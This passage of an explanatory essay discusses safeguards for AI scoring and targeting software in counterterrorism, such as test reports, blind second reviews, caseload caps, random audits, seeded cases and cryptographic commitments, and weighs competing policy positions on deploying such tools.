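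The report should also list the people and conditions that the data do not cover. For the phone-scoring software that flagged the spare-parts trader, the list might include cross-border traders, journalists and anyone with a second-hand phone. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* describes a similar gap in targeting software. Aid workers travel in organised convoys and armoured vehicles and keep in contact with armed groups, so their activity can look military, and the red cross and other protected emblems seem to be missing from the training data. The article proposes a pass/fail test that the software fails if it recommends a strike when such an emblem is present. Commanders would also have to confirm that a system had been validated for local aid workers and civilians. Testers could stage the emblem test with a few marked vehicles, but the list of gaps would omit any that nobody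 had thought of.

An agency can ignore a test report. Liberty Investigates reported that British police lobbied to keep their biased face-search system, and that nobody had told the Information Commissioner's Office about the bias. The agency should therefore set the highest acceptable error rate before it sees the results, and the testers should send those results directly to the regulator. Someone other than the developers should run the tests. McKendrick cites a 2013 study of American tools for predicting reoffending, which found that researchers had usually validated each tool in only one or two US studies, often run by its developers.

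### What the official writes down

After the airstrike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the US military said it had no way of knowing whether AI had helped select the target. A *decision record* would have shown whether it had. For each case, such a record lists the data and model versions, the score, the threshold, the other evidence, and the reviewer's reasons and doubts.

An inspector with this record can run the same model on the same data and see whether the trader scores 95 again, but only if the agency has saved both. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) points out that some systems change their rules after every decision, so a rule can be obsolete by the time anyone discloses it. Outsiders also need to be able to use the record. Branka Marijan, writing for CIGI, wants militaries to document decisions in a form that supports independent review, "not just internal record keeping".

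Reviewers' doubts are the hardest part to record. If the form has a box for "I have considered all the evidence", reviewers will tick it whether or not they have. It is better to ask for the strongest fact in the person's favour, because an inspector can check whether the file contained a stronger one. Even then, an official may have acted for reasons other than those recorded.

### A second reader who hasn't seen the score

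In a *blind second assessment*, another analyst reviews the evidence and writes down a conclusion before seeing the score or the first reviewer's opinion. This guards against automation bias and avoids the problem with police line-ups built around a face match.

Suppose the software wrongly flags 100 people and a reviewer catches 60 of the errors. A second reader who is equally good and works independently would catch 24 of the remaining 40, leaving 16. If the second reader knows a colleague has approved the case and agrees without checking half the time, 28 errors would remain. In practice the second reader would probably catch fewer errors than this, because both readers will tend to miss the same difficult cases.

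The agency must also stop the second reader from changing the answer later, as some West Point cadets did after receiving wrong advice. If both readers rely on a phone record from the phone's previous owner, they can independently reach the same wrong conclusion.

### Never the score alone

Many proposals would bar officials from acting on a score alone. McKendrick writes that a prediction should never be a standard of proof in its own right and should serve as "a cue for human attention". Such a rule addresses cases where a lead becomes the main ground for an action without anyone deciding that it should.

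The weak version of the rule requires an official to have some evidence besides the score. Almost worthless evidence can easily satisfy it, as when Lavender's reviewers reportedly checked only that a target was male. The strong version requires the other evidence to be enough to justify the action without the score.

The strong version is much easier to check, but it can rule out action against someone who is probably a threat. In the airport example, a flagged traveller has about a 0.9 percent chance of being a threat. Suppose officers then find independent evidence that is 1,000 times more common among threats than among innocent people. Together, the flag and the evidence raise the chance to about 90 percent. The evidence alone would raise it only to about 1 percent, so the strong version would forbid action.

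That 90 percent depends on measured error rates and independent evidence. If an agency can show both, it has a reasonable case for letting the score count. Otherwise the strong version is safer, because nobody can say how much the score should add.

### A limit on cases

A *caseload cap* limits how many cases one reviewer may decide in a day. If a proper review takes 45 minutes and a reviewer has six hours for reading, the cap should be eight. If the software sends 40 flags, 32 have to wait.

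The cap works only if a flag has no effect until someone reviews it. Managers then have to hire more reviewers, raise the threshold or accept a backlog, and an inspector can see any of these choices. If unreviewed names go onto the watchlist by default, the cap makes matters worse. The agency should also log how long each file was open, because a reviewer with eight files could still approve each in 20 seconds without reading it.

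### Mixing other files into the queue

A second reader who receives only flagged cases can guess that the software flagged all of them. The agency can prevent this by mixing in the files of randomly chosen people whom the software did not flag. Suppose readers see 100 flagged and 100 unflagged files without knowing which is which. If they recommend action on 30 of the flagged people and 28 of the others, either the flags carry almost no information or the readers can't recognise it. If the numbers are 30 and 3, the flags reflect something the readers also find suspicious, although the software and the readers may both be relying on the same misleading travel pattern.

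A *random audit* goes further and investigates some of these people. Investigating flagged people measures how many flags are right. Finding the threats the software misses is much harder. In the airport example, auditors would have to investigate about a million unflagged travellers to expect to find one. Concentrating on people who scored just below the threshold would work better, though it would still miss a terrorist with a very low score. Audits also intrude on people whom nobody suspects, which is a reason to start with records the agency already holds and to delete the copies afterwards.

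Someone outside the agency should choose the sample. Kroll and colleagues warn that an operator can have a computer repeat a random draw thousands of times until it produces the desired result. They suggest setting the starting number for the draw by a public procedure, such as rolling dice, so that anyone can reproduce the selection.

The agency can also slip *seeded cases*, files with known answers, in among the real ones, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. One file might describe, under an invented name, a trader whom investigators have thoroughly cleared. If reviewers recommend action in 30 of 100 such files, they miss about 30 percent of errors of this kind, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 22 to 40 percent. Most human review of AI has no such figure. Seeding may also keep reviewers alert. Kroll and colleagues cite research on guards in which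 unpredictable procedures reduced boredom and improved vigilance.

Seeded files test the reviewers, not the software's ability to find undiscovered terrorists, because the answers come from solved cases. The agency also has to keep invented names off real watchlists.

### Learning from other people's mistakes

An *incident repository* collects failures so that agencies can learn from one another's. If a police force discovers that its software attributes second-hand phones to their previous owners, every other user of that software should check for the same fault. The public AI Incident Database gathers press reports of harm, including wrongful arrests after face matches. For the military, a Just Security article goes further and calls on Congress to require the Pentagon to disclose which targeting algorithms were involved whenever civilians are harmed, even if the software only supported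 a human decision.

Incident repositories contain only the errors that somebody noticed and reported. Ten incidents could come from 100 flags or from a million, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the entries alone. An agency that reports honestly may also look worse than one that hides its failures.

Reviewers outside the chain of command can look for errors that the unit doesn't want to find. Amsterdam gave journalists access to its welfare model and to data on what happened to the people the model had flagged, and Lighthouse Reports spent eight months running its own tests. An intelligence agency could not give reporters its files, but Privacy International (2025) argues that regulators and independent researchers can examine a system confidentially, so trade secrets don't justify refusing them access. Outside reviewers still depend on outcome data, which welfare offices usually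 have but intelligence agencies often lack.

### Sealing the record

A decision record is only useful if nobody rewrites it after the action goes wrong. Ordinary computer logs don't guarantee this, since a log is a file that someone with access can edit. A *cryptographic commitment*, which Kroll and colleagues compare to a document in a sealed envelope, lets an agency prove later that a record is unchanged without publishing it. A simple version works like this:

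1. The agency finishes the record and adds a long random number, called the opening key.
2. It runs the record and the key through a public mathematical function, which produces a short string of characters. This string is the commitment.
3. It publishes the string, or sends it to an oversight body, and keeps the record and the key secret.
4. Years later, a court orders the agency to hand over both. An expert runs the function again, and if the result matches the old string, the record is the one that the agency sealed.

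If an official had changed the score from 89 to 95 in the meantime, the strings would not match. Finding another record and key that produce the same string is practically impossible. The string also reveals nothing about the record, because it was computed with a random key. If it had been computed without one, an outsider who guessed the rest of the record could try all 101 possible scores and see which one produced the published string.

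Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, applied such methods to secret surveillance orders in US federal courts. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that a supplier can also commit to its training data without revealing them, which would let an inspector check later whether the supplier had swapped the dataset.

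A commitment proves only that a record existed by a certain time. An official can still seal a false record or write down the reasons only after deciding. The agency can also destroy the key. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court might then assume the missing file would have hurt the agency's case, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence. An official could also seal two records for each case, one approving the action and one rejecting it, and later open whichever looked better. To prevent that, the oversight body should give each case a number and accept only one final record for it.

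A related tool, the *zero-knowledge proof*, lets an agency prove a statement about secret information without revealing the information. The agency commits to its program, the trader's data and his score, then proves that this program, given these data, produces this score. It can also prove that the score would have been the same if he had been a woman. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a record system that allows public audits of this kind even when the rules are secret. These proofs show that an agency applied its rule consistently but not that the rule is good, so a program that flagged every cross-border trader would pass.

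### One travel ban, inspected twice

Suppose the spare-parts trader books a flight to a trade fair, and the agency bans him from flying. Its policy requires reasonable grounds to believe that he carries messages for a terrorist group, and it forbids a ban based on the score alone. A year later an inspector opens the file.

In the first version of the case, the file contains his name, the number 95, a date and an official's approval. The inspector can confirm that an authorised person approved the ban and that a score existed. The absence of other evidence looks bad, but the official says there was other intelligence that nobody wrote down, and the inspector can't prove otherwise.

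In the second version, the agency has used the safeguards described above. According to its test report, investigators looked into 400 randomly chosen flagged people and found 12 threats, or 3 percent, and the test data included no cross-border traders. The decision record lists one other piece of evidence, a customs report that the trader had met a "suspected courier". The first reviewer relied on it. The second reader, who had not seen the score, noticed that customs had opened its inquiry only after receiving the flag. This reader also noticed that the "suspected courier" was another parts dealer whom the same software had flagged, and wrote "insufficient". A senior official approved the ban anyway, noting that the fair would open on Monday.

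| What the inspector asks | Score and approval only | With the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Did the score pass the threshold? | Unknown, because the file gives no threshold | Yes, 95 against 90 |
| Does the saved model produce the same score? | Nobody saved the model | Yes |
| How often are such flags right? | Unknown | About 3 percent of the time (roughly 2 to 5); unknown for traders |
| What other evidence was there? | Whatever the official now remembers | A customs report that depended on the flags |
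| Did anyone weigh the evidence? | Somebody approved the ban | Two reviewers did, and one objected |
| Has the record changed since? | Unknown | No, it matches the commitment |
| Was the ban sound? | Unknown | No |

The inspector can now conclude that the ban was unsound without knowing whether the trader is a courier. The safeguards did not prevent the ban, because the senior official had the power to overrule the second reader, but that official now has to defend the decision on the written evidence. The inspector still cannot check everything, for example whether a colleague informally told the second reader the score.

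### Cost, delay, leaks and evasion

Privacy International concedes that safeguards for these systems are "both costly and time consuming". Their cost varies widely. If an agency proposes 1,000 travel bans a year and a second reading of each takes three hours, it needs about two more full-time analysts. Thoroughly investigating 300 flagged people at 40 hours each would take about seven analysts a year. Cryptographic commitments cost much less. Frankle and colleagues report that even their more elaborate cryptography runs efficiently at the scale of the federal judiciary, but Kroll and colleagues warn that their own methods can be inefficient for some applications. A small agency might have to share testers with others, but without any testing it could hardly know whether a system is worth its cost.

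Delay is a stronger objection when an attack may be hours away. Writing and sealing a short record takes minutes, so urgency rarely justifies having none. The second reading can come later if the action is reversible. For example, an official could stop the trader from boarding tonight, with the ban lapsing after 24 hours unless a second reader supports it. A lethal strike can't be reversed, so any second reading has to come before it.

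Detailed records also give a spy or a leaker more to steal. The agency can limit this risk by restricting access and logging everyone who opens a file, and the commitments themselves don't reveal what the records contain. Publishing the daily number of commitments, however, might reveal a burst of activity before an operation. The agency could avoid this by sending each commitment to the oversight body immediately and publishing a single combined commitment every month.

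Terrorists might use published information to escape detection. Kroll and colleagues give the example of tax cheats, who would change their returns if they knew which signs the tax authority looked for. An overall error rate would help terrorists much less. McKendrick suggests that agencies could release measures of performance without describing the method, for instance by telling air travellers that a model had halved the number of searches. Publishing the list of gaps in the data is more dangerous, because a courier who learned that an agency had no data on couriers without phones could stop carrying one. Agencies should give the list to reviewers and inspectors and publish only a summary. Some random checks also help, because they can still catch a courier who avoids every known sign.

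### Regulate, bar or move faster

McKendrick argues that well-regulated prediction can protect lives and be more transparent and fair than present practice. An agency can measure a model's errors, which it rarely does for an officer's hunches. McKendrick would make validation a condition of use, retire models that don't predict well enough, and allow only pre-authorised models to search the data, so that analysts could not look up whomever they liked. Testing before use and limiting how a model adapts would reduce performance somewhat, which McKendrick accepts for the sake of fair use.

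That bargain would require the public to accept broader agency access to data about them, including wholesale collection of a kind that McKendrick says liberal democracies do not currently consider for counterterrorism. McKendrick also concedes that predicting terrorism accurately enough may prove impossible, in which case the state would have collected the data for nothing.

Privacy International says governments should not design or deploy AI for counterterrorism until they have shown that they can comply with human rights law. It also says some risks can't be adequately mitigated. Human rights assessments would begin before the design stage, involve the people affected, and take account of existing surveillance. The results would be public and could lead to a project being cancelled.

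This position keeps untested systems switched off, whereas under most existing rules the people a system flags bear the risk that comes with using it untested. But banning the software wouldn't end profiling. Border officers would still choose passengers by judgement, and the Canadian inspectors found that officers' choices were documented even less well than the software's. A strict ban on design could also prevent the tests that might show whether a system complies.

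Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, defends the opposite priority. His January 2026 memo treated delay as the greater risk. According to Just Security, the UN General Assembly also called for scaling up AI in its latest counterterrorism strategy review, to catch up with terrorists' use of technology. Missing information can lead to deaths. McKendrick recounts that before the British soldier Lee Rigby was murdered in 2013, a social media platform had closed 11 accounts linked to one of the attackers. A parliamentary committee described an exchange on one of those accounts as the single piece of evidence that could have prevented the attack.

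That case supports sharing information faster, but it offers little evidence on whether to skip tests, since the platform's failure was that nobody passed the exchange on. The benefits lost through caution are also as hard to measure as the attacks that screening prevents. Hegseth's argument is strongest for systems that are testable and plainly useful, such as software that finds vehicles in drone video, where a year's delay could lead to deaths on both sides. It is weakest for predictions about a person's loyalties, because flagging people sooner doesn't help if most of the flags are wrong.

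The three positions differ most over software whose sensitivity nobody can measure well, like the program that flagged the trader. Hegseth's reasoning would favour using it now and improving it later. McKendrick's conditions would let its flags direct attention if they were right often enough to be worth following up, but not serve as proof. Privacy International would keep it switched off until the state could show that it complied with the law. For ten minutes of questions at an airport, McKendrick's position seems the most reasonable, because random audits can show whether the questions are worth asking. For a ban, a detention or a strike, Privacy International's burden of proof is hard to reject, because a state can't show that acting on a flag was necessary if it can't say how often such flags are right.
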